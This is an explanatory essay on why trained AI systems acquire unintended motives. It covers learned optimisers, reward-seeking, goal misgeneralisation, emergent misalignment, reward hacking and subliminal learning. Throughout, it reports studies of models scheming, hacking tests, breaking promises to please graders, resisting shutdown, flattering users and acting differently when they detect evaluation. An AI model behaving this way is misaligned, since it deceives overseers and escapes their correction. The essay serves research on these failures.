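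Programmers choose the reward, but the training process selects the learned optimiser's objective, and it may select any objective that scores well. Suppose a network is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the network might go to a door or, just as skilfully, to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues expect a learned optimiser to pursue its own objective fairly reliably in new situations, because it computes its actions from that objective.

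They also offer a toy model of when training would produce search at all. Let P be the optimisation that training can supply, in bits, and N the number of different situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. The network does x bits of search for itself whenever it meets a situation, and building in that ability costs training f(x) bits. Each situation then receives:

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Training must spread its optimisation across all the situations, while the network can apply its whole search to the current one. In the table, P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x², a function chosen only for illustration.

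| Situations | Best amount of search | Bits per situation | Bits without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 bit | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 bits | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 bits | 10 | 5 |

Search hardly helps when there are 20 situations but doubles the total when there are 200. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications. They also note that penalising slow computation during training pushes the other way, towards ready-made habits.

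*Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* argues that training shapes a system's behaviour more than the system's own reasoning about consequences does. A training process has far more computing power and time than the system it produces, and it can use the actual consequences of actions where the system would have to predict them. Children avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts. They don't work out how an injured toe would affect their chances of having descendants, since natural selection has in effect done that work for them. The argument is good for systems that must respond at once, but weaker for language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A commenter on the essay suggested that powerful systems would use habits for most decisions and explicit thought for novel ones, and the novel decisions are the ones that matter for predicting behaviour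 outside training.

### Is reward a goal or a shaping force?

Hubinger and colleagues did not assume that a network would adopt the reward as its objective. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, went further in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that mainly care about the reward signal. He defends the essay in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*.

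Turner argues that reward mechanically strengthens the computations that led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the computations running just before each press concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. The robot may later discover that it could press the button itself, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button. If it cares about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to care about something else. Turner would therefore expect the robot to keep tidying after someone unplugs the button, whereas a robot that wanted reward would stop or try to plug the button back in.

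Critics answer that a system with a good understanding of its situation could do whatever it expects to be rewarded for. In training, this would earn at least as much reward as trying to complete the task, and more wherever the scoring is faulty, so gradient descent should come to favour it. Turner replies that training which selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. This is true only while the two coincide. If a programming exercise includes a faulty test that only a wrong answer passes, a system pursuing reward will get more of it than one trying to write correct programs. The critics' case is therefore stronger the more mistakes the scoring contains.

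Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. He had reasoned that a system would acquire its main goals before it learned what reward was. But language models learn about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it from the start.

Turner also denies that cheating on tasks shows that a model is pursuing reward. A model that writes the expected answers into a program, so that the program passes its tests without doing the calculation, has exploited a badly specified task. It has not altered the reward signal, and may not be pursuing reward at all. Anthropic ran an experiment that tried to lead its model Claude step by step into rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that Claude seldom tampered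 with its reward function, but weaker evidence about why it did anything else, because a system can also choose ordinary actions for the sake of reward.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* tries to put these hypotheses into one framework. Training strengthens a motive to the extent that the motive leads to actions that get it strengthened. If the reward is the only thing that decides what survives training, several kinds of motive can do equally well:

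- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or wants to keep its influence over how the finished system behaves. (The influence of a motive inside one network takes the place of copies here.)
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, and behaves well in training so that it will have the power to get it later.
- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives and habits that together earn high reward.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the older worry about reward-seeking to systems that pursue things closely related to reward. This matters for testing because these systems can respond differently to the same offer. If developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, a reward-seeker accepts, but a system that wants to keep its influence declines, since accepting would prompt the developers to train the behaviour away.

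The chance that a motive governs a trained model depends on how likely it was to be there before training, as well as on how well it does in training. Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, habits copied from text are 50 times as likely as reward-seeking to govern a model's behaviour, and that training then favours reward-seeking by a factor of ten. Habits are still five times as likely. Nobody has measured either number for a real model, so the framework helps to organise the disagreement but can't yet settle it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, acknowledges a larger gap, that a system's own reflection on its motives might matter more than training does.

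### The coin at the end of the level

A system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

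An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so the raw scores are misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got 59.13% of the moved coins, only slightly more than the 55.50% that a baseline agent got. It may have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues let the agents pass through the wall at the end of the level to test whether they were heading for the wall or simply moving right. Agents reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

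Agents in other games also learned to pursue substitutes for what their training rewarded. One agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it had.

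More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment with the same result, and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right misses the coin in that level but gets it in all the others, so it scores 9.99 out of 10 on average. Ordinary training maximises this average, so it puts very little pressure on the agent to change. Training can instead minimise the agent's largest shortfall on any level, which here is the full 10 points. The paper proves that training prevents the failure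 if it comes close enough to this minimum. In its experiments, existing versions of the method reduced the failure but did not always eliminate it.

These results show that an agent need not pursue the thing that earned its reward. They provide little evidence about whether it was pursuing anything in Hubinger's sense. Langosco and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate learned optimisation, and a habit of moving right while avoiding obstacles would explain the CoinRun behaviour. The agents were also small networks that had not been trained on text about reward, so the results provide little evidence about whether a language model could come to pursue reward itself.

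### Planning inside a network

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it searches. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine uses a search written by its programmers to examine future positions. Jenner and colleagues switched that search off, so any looking ahead had to happen within the network.

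They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for every square of the board, which made the following experiment possible:

1. Make a small change to the position that alters the best move, and record Leela's internal numbers for the changed position.
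2. Run Leela on the original position, but replace the numbers for one square, at one stage of the calculation, with those from the changed position.
3. See how much less likely Leela becomes to choose the correct first move.

Leela's choice of first move seems to depend on the square where the player's second move will land, which would not be expected if Leela considered only the current position. Interfering with that square partway through the calculation reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Interfering with the most important other square, excluding the one that had been changed and the one the first move goes to, would on average turn 50% into about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple program to read the player's second move from Leela's internal numbers before the first had been played, and it was right 92% of the time.

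The evidence that Leela, a chess network, looks ahead comes from puzzles chosen because looking ahead was likely, so Leela may not do it in most positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's look-ahead depends heavily on the position, can extend to seven moves (counting both players'), and seems to cover several lines of play. That last finding brings Leela closer to being a learned optimiser, which has to compare options rather than just foresee one. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead in deciding what the network does.

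Language models also plan, at least over short distances. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that when its model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, internal patterns for candidate rhymes were active before it began the second line. After a line ending in "grab it", for example, the pattern for "rabbit" was active. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead. When they added the pattern for "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green", although this spoiled the rhyme.

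So networks trained only to choose the next move or the next word can learn to work towards a later one. Neither example involves a goal that lasts beyond the game or the poem. Neither suggests that the network was pursuing reward, since it was looking ahead to a strong move or a good rhyme.

### The flattering GPT-4o

A real counterpart to the invented chatbot appeared on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its explanations that April and May, it said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

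For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 with users.

| Weight on the main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer, but training would strengthen honesty in one case and flattery in the other.

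OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy.

The case supports the explanation from raters, with ordinary users as the raters. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of users' ratings. It also doesn't show why the model flattered users, because a stronger habit, a desire for users' approval and a desire for reward would each have produced more flattery after the change.

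### Testing for reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent experiment designed to separate these possibilities. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal. The researchers therefore trained models further on invented documents to give them contrasting beliefs about the grader, then compared the models' behaviour.

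In one test, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor, and documents described what the grader rewarded. A model that cared most about finishing tasks would break the promise whatever the documents said, and a model that cared about honesty would keep it. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from training that focused on capabilities, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. The model often stated the basis for this choice in its written reasoning.

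The tendency to side with the grader generally rose during reinforcement learning, which suggests that it came partly from this training and not just from any value the documents had taught the model to place on honesty or success. Højmark and colleagues also trained another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33% before this training to 86% after it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a similar trend, in which a model in capabilities-focused training relied increasingly on hints about reward when they conflicted with direct instructions.

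This seems to us the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model pursue high grades. It does not refute Turner's prediction, which concerns systems that interfere with the reward signal itself, because breaking a promise to finish a task does not interfere with that signal. But it does make his argument less reassuring, because a model that pursues high grades against its developers' intentions could do harm without interfering with the signal. The o3 result comes from a version trained for capability, and later safety training might remove the tendency or only hide it.

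METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in a brief independent investigation published in August 2026 that an attack by agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked.

Written reasoning about scores is hard to interpret. A model that writes "to get a higher reward" may mean only "to do well". It may be repeating what it has read about AI systems, or it may want the reward as a means to another goal. Comments on Turner's defence suggest an intermediate view, that models such as o3 want to "solve the task" as a grader would define it, at least in programming. Such a model would tamper with a test to make it pass, but might have no interest in raising its reward when it had no task.

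### Why do some models resist being switched off?

In some tests, language models have interfered with a command that would have shut them down before they finished their work. There are at least three possible explanations for this, and they lead to different predictions, so the behaviour does not necessarily show an instinct for survival.

Natural selection would explain why a model resists being switched off if earlier models had left more successors because they resisted. But developers decide which models to build on, and they would be unlikely to choose one that ignored a shutdown command. Reinforcement learning could produce similar behaviour without such a history of selection if it rewarded models for finishing tasks and so strengthened a habit of getting around obstacles.

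Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that protecting itself helps a system achieve almost any goal. This means-end reasoning doesn't require a history of competition either. Langosco and colleagues cite the argument as a reason to worry about capable systems that have learned the wrong goal. If such reasoning explains how models behave in the tests, they should resist when a shutdown would leave the task unfinished, and stop resisting when the work is done or another system will complete it.

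A model may also resist shutdown in a test because its training text contains many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and it continues such a story when the test resembles one. Or it may have misunderstood what it was supposed to do. If someone asks it to complete every task and then mentions that a shutdown is coming, it has two conflicting instructions and no indication of which takes priority.

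When experimenters made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, models generally resisted much less, and in some tests they did not resist at all. This is evidence against a strong drive to survive at any cost, since such a drive should persist however the request is worded. It suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the original resistance.

It still does not rule out means-end reasoning. A model whose goal is to do what it has been asked would have a reason to avoid shutdown when only the task seemed to matter, but would lose that reason once the request included allowing shutdown. A better test would keep the wording the same and vary whether shutdown would interfere with the model's goals. If resistance depended on that interference, the result would favour Omohundro's explanation. If it depended on how closely the scene resembled science fiction, the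 result would favour imitation.

Even that test would work only if the model behaved the same way outside it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural tests. A model that recognised the shutdown scene as a test might comply because it expected the testers to reward compliance, which would make it a reward-seeker.

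## What explains behaviour that training did not select for?

Two training runs can reward exactly the same behaviour and still produce models that differ in other ways. As with the CoinRun agents, we can't predict from the rewards alone what a model will do in situations that never came up in training. In several recent experiments, training changed how models behaved in such situations, often in a direction that nobody had rewarded. These changes are by-products, like the spandrels of St Mark's.

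### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in ordinary conversation. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and adds new ones.

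The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, which here means harmful or malicious. These included praise for Nazis, lies and dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

Neither of the two control models became broadly misaligned. One was trained on secure code written in reply to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security.

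The second control is more informative because training made the same code more probable in both cases. If only the outputs that training strengthened mattered, both models should give the same answers about making money. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can produce flawed code for a teacher without malice, whereas slipping flaws into a stranger's program is hard to explain without it. Even if training strengthens a response only to a particular request, the difference in requests does not explain why only one model gave malicious answers about making money, since neither set of requests was about that.

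The control later showed some misalignment too. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and found almost none in the standard test, but 7.1% of the answers were misaligned when they worded the questions as though a teacher were preparing class materials. In GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%. Context also affected the original insecure-code model, whose misalignment rate rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

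### Features that control the misalignment

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect does not depend on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, but correct advice on the same subjects did not.

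Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A score contains much less information than a written example, so the model can't have copied its malicious behaviour from the details of someone else's answers. The researchers suggest that training drew on something already present in the model.

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 features, of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. Then they added each of these to the original model's activity while it was writing. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters.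 Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

The proposed explanation is that a model learns internal features for many kinds of speaker during pretraining, because the pretraining text contains many kinds. A feature for malicious speakers makes insecure code more probable, so gradient descent strengthens that feature when the training examples contain insecure code. The same feature also affects answers about money and medicine.

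In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model could make as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the text most associated with these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same content did. It therefore seems to matter that the model is trained to give the villainous answers itself.

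Features of this kind can improve predictions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The score rose when more of the examples were bad, and measuring only the model's answers would have given no warning of this.

### When the prompt permits cheating

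Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting faults in how a task is scored. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained much like Anthropic's commercial models became misaligned in other ways when they learned to hack programming tasks. The researchers then told the models in the prompt that the hacking was acceptable. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the training still rewarded the hacking.

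*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a smaller experiment of the same type. It uses 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution fails. A model can pass by ending the program before the tests run, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the answers the tests expect. The wording of the prompt can vary widely. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), one prompt asks the model to hack because this will help the developers find weak points, while another says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack.

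The experiment separates selection from generalisation by changing the prompt while keeping the reward the same. A program that ends before its tests run earns the same score whichever prompt is used. If the resulting models differ on other tasks, the difference must come from what they learned along with that behaviour, not from which behaviour the scoring favoured.

Selection may still explain this behaviour if we apply it to a model's internal computations instead of its behaviour. On Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Those computations may amount to following an instruction if the prompt permits hacking, and to cheating if it doesn't. This seems right to us, but it makes prediction harder, because developers would have to know which computations produced the hack, and they can't tell that from the score.

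A less reassuring possibility is that the model still learns to misbehave, but only when the prompt resembles the one in training. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly. The trained model showed no misalignment on other questions when the instruction was harmless or the opposite of the original. When they restored the original instruction, 11.6% of its answers to those questions were misaligned, rising to 21.6% if the wrong answers used in training came from another model.

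They did not use reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's models wrote out their reasoning during training, which may help. In another of their tests, on DeepSeek-V3.1, training with written reasoning lowered the rate under the original instruction to 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier version without it. So it is unclear how much of the improvement at Anthropic was a real absence of misalignment and how much was misalignment the tests did not trigger.

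The timing of the permission may also matter. *Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the wider misalignment. The documents only supplied background, whereas permission in the prompt is present when the model hacks.

Reward hacking does not always have such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to hack real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Again, knowing that training had rewarded hacking would not have been enough to predict these results.

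### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger by-product in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
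4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model trained on lists of numbers from a teacher model that favours cats often says "cat" more than it did before. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4%. The training reinforced only lists of numbers, so an account based on selection alone gives no reason to expect the student's animal preferences to change.

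Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about gradients, which a model with two weights can illustrate. Suppose that raising the first weight by one unit increases the model's preference for cats by 1 and its score for the number 845 by 2, while raising the second weight by the same amount increases the preference by 3 and the score by 1.

1. Training the teacher to like cats moves the weights in the ratio 1 to 3, say by 0.01 and 0.03. Its liking for cats rises by 0.10.
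2. The same movement raises its score for 845 by 0.05, although nobody intended this.
3. The student starts from the original weights and learns to match the teacher's score for 845. Gradient descent moves its weights in the ratio 2 to 1, say by 0.01 and 0.005.
4. The student's liking for cats therefore rises by 0.025.

The result holds even if the number becomes less likely. Suppose the second weight lowers the score for 845 instead of raising it. Training the teacher to like cats would then lower the score by 0.01. To copy this, the student would lower its first weight by, say, 0.002 and raise its second by 0.001, so its liking for cats would still rise by 0.001.

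This happens because the same connection between cats and numbers comes in twice. Let c stand for the effects of the weights on the liking for cats and n for their effects on the score. The overlap between them, n · c, is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 in the first example and 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1 in the second. The teacher's training changes the score in proportion to the overlap, and the student's training converts that change back into a liking for cats in proportion to the same overlap:

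change in the student's liking = positive constant × (n · c)²

A square can't be negative, so one small step never reduces the student's preference for cats. If the student had started from different weights, its own overlap could be different. The formula would then multiply two different numbers, and their product could be positive or negative.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof covers only the first small step and that later steps may no longer follow the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tracked small image-recognition networks over many steps and reports that the gradient alignment persisted and contributed to the transfer.

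### How much must the models share?

The argument shows that a shared starting point is sufficient for transfer under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether it is necessary, using small language models that differed in their random weights before pretraining, the order of their pretraining text, or both. They counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher did.

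| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student exceeded every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Text order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last figure is well above chance, so transfer can occur between models with different starting points. But it is usually very weak, roughly as one would expect if the gradient argument were the main explanation and something else contributed a little.

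Part of the signal was quite simple. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that preserved only how often the teacher put each number first in a list. These lists still produced between 40% and 92% of the transfer in one family of models, and between 5% and 36% in another. Earlier researchers had found that related changes mostly removed the effect in models trained to follow instructions.

The effect can also be fragile. When Nief and colleagues asked the wolf-trained student the same questions without the system prompt used in training, the rate fell to about 13%. They also report that transfer disappears if training adjusts all the weights rather than a small add-on. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer under those conditions in one small model.

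Subliminal learning is also relevant to the claim that AI systems evolve as populations, because heredity is one of Lewontin's conditions. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models in which each student became the next teacher. If a trait reached the first student, it usually faded slowly or held steady in later generations. A lineage of models could therefore inherit a trait that nobody had selected or even noticed. Selection could act on the trait later if it began to affect which models people copied.

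### Why evolution produces so much symmetry

The by-products described so far come from connections inside particular models. Biologists have found a more general explanation. Some unselected forms are common because many more genomes produce them than produce other forms.

An imaginary animal has four spots on each side of its body, each either black or white. Its genome has nine letters, each 0 or 1. If the first letter is 1, the next four set the colours on the left, the right side copies them, and the last four letters have no effect. If the first letter is 0, four letters set the left side and four set the right.

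There are 512 genomes and 256 possible patterns, of which 16 are symmetric. Each asymmetric pattern comes from exactly one genome. Each symmetric pattern comes from 17, since 16 genomes produce it by copying and one produces it by coincidence. Symmetric patterns are therefore only 6% of the patterns, but 53% of the genomes produce them. If mutations are random, symmetry will be common even if it is useless.

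Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, found a much stronger effect in simulations. The simulated genomes encoded rules for how square tiles stick together, and selection favoured shapes made of 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, all equally fit. The 17 most symmetric, just over a millionth of the total, made up about 30% of the shapes that evolved.

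They explain this with the old idea of monkeys at typewriters. A monkey is extremely unlikely to type a particular sequence of 1,000 digits. But if the computer treats its typing as a program, 21 correct characters are enough to print "01" 500 times. Patterns with short descriptions are easier to hit by accident, because fewer characters have to be right. Mathematically, the probability of a form p has an upper limit:

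P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

Here K(p) is roughly the length of the shortest description of the form, and a and b are constants that depend on the system. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper limit. Some simple forms may still be rare, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

Selection can act only on forms that appear. If a useful symmetric shape turns up once in a thousand mutations and a slightly better irregular one once in a billion, a population will often settle on the symmetric shape before the better one appears. Johnston and colleagues therefore argue that a strong bias toward certain variants arising can outweigh differences in fitness.

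Real molecules fit this picture fairly well. The structures that random 30-letter RNA sequences were calculated to fold into most often also tended to be the most common in a database of natural RNA, with a correlation of 0.71. For broad classes of shape in longer RNA, the correlation was 0.92. Groups of proteins that bind together in nature are also far more symmetric than arrangements picked at random from those possible.

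This is good evidence that the supply of variants matters, but it doesn't rule out selection for symmetry in any particular protein. Johnston and colleagues concede that the very close match between their tile model and real proteins is probably partly luck. They also expect the bias towards simple forms to be weaker in traits that many genes affect a little. Because many genomes produce each simple form, mutations disturb simple forms less, so some of their success could be due to selection for robustness to mutation, known as "survival of the flattest".

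Evidence from whole bodies is scarcer. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the same bias towards simplicity in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, which are branching figures that a computer draws from a few "genes". But it warns that the bias will be harder to demonstrate in the development of real animals.

### Simple rules in neural networks

A network's weights are similar to the letters of a genome, since many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023, later published in *Nature Communications*), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether simple behaviours are more common in networks too.

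Their networks received seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible rules for assigning outputs. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the rest. About 18 billion billion rules fit the training examples. Picking one of these rules at random would do no better on the test than guessing. The trained networks did much better when the correct rule was simple.

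Mingard and colleagues explain this by how many weight settings produce each rule. When they gave networks random weights, simple rules came up far more often than complicated ones. Training then eliminates rules that do not fit the examples. Suppose one random setting in a thousand gives a simple rule, one in a billion gives a complicated rule, and both rules fit. Someone who kept drawing random settings until one fitted would get the simple rule a million times as often as the complicated one. Their predictions from this random sampling closely matched what trained networks learned.

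The researchers also weakened the bias by making the initial random weights larger. These networks did worse when the correct rule was simple, and every network did badly when the rule was very complicated. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the bias and saw the effect on generalisation.

The bias toward simple rules has to be very strong to help. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of possible rules, so complicated rules can together be more likely than simple ones unless each becomes correspondingly less likely. Even in the weakened networks, the simplest rules were about 10^25 times as likely as an average rule, but that bias was still too weak to help.

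### What the optimiser adds

A trained model's behaviour can depend on how training searches for weights, as well as on how many settings of the weights produce each behaviour. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its only training example requires u + 2v = 5. Infinitely many settings fit. Gradient descent starting from zero moves v twice as fast as u, because v has twice the effect, and stops at u = 1 and v = 2. A method that always moves both weights by equal amounts stops when both are about 1.67. On a new example where the correct output is u alone, the first model outputs 1 and the second about 1.67, although both fit the training example perfectly. Starting from different weights would also change the outputs.

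Mingard and colleagues accept that the optimiser may add its own bias. They found that random sampling predicts the main trends, while details such as the training settings cause smaller deviations. Those details may have larger effects on the by-products of fine-tuning. In Nief and colleagues' experiments with the wolf, training adjusted only an add-on to the network, and the researchers varied its rank, which limits how many independent ways the weights can change. With the rest of the procedure unchanged, the student mentioned wolves in 1.2% of its answers at rank 1, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank therefore made a large difference to what the student learned besides numbers.

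Simplicity might also help explain emergent misalignment, since "be malicious" seems a simpler rule than "sabotage Python programs but be helpful otherwise". Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others which found that broad and narrow misalignment have separate representations inside a model, and that fine-tuning reaches the broad one by default. But the networks in Mingard and colleagues' experiments began with random weights, whereas a language model begins fine-tuning with everything it learned in pretraining. Being malicious may be easy to reach only because pretraining has already built features for malicious speakers. To predict emergent misalignment from simplicity, researchers would have to estimate before fine-tuning how easily a particular model could reach each kind of solution, for both the teaching examples and the silent sabotage.

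## Can one theory cover organisms and engineered systems?

A bias towards simple forms appears both in simulated evolution and in neural networks, which suggests that a single theory might cover the two. Researchers have proposed several such theories, some of which also cover minerals, stars and brains. However, wide coverage is easy to achieve, because a theory that rules nothing out is compatible with every case. A good theory should also rule out some outcomes, and ideally someone should have used it to predict something previously unknown.

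### Universal Darwinism

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all real gains in knowledge come from blind variation and selective retention. This process needs a way to produce variants without prior information about which will work, a consistent way to select the ones that do, and a way to preserve them. Campbell applied this to creative thought as well as to evolution.

In 1983 Richard Dawkins argued that complex adaptation anywhere in the universe must have come from cumulative selection, a view he called "universal Darwinism". *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) quotes a later version of the argument, in which he claims that no other known theory could even in principle explain organised complexity.

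In 2001 David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn defined selection as repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some variants to leave more copies than others. They applied this definition to evolution, the immune system and the way animals learn from the consequences of their actions. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* defends behavioural selection theory, which also extends selection to learning by individuals.

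The 2001 definition covers designed variation because it does not say where variants come from. Campbell's version needs an extra step to cover it. He held that earlier blind trials made foresight possible as a shortcut, and that thinking still involves blind trials at some level. An engineer who designs a flattering chatbot on her first attempt would be using knowledge that she or others had gained by trial and error, and she may have rejected several designs in her head.

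That may well be true, but it makes a counterexample hard to find, because a defender can say that any blind trials nobody sees must have happened earlier or inside someone's mind. Gradient descent is an awkward case for the theory, because it calculates which way to move without trying the alternatives, and a trained network seems to be a clear example of organised complexity. A universal Darwinist can answer that the people who invented the procedure evolved. But that explains why people can train networks and leaves unexplained why a particular network flatters its users.

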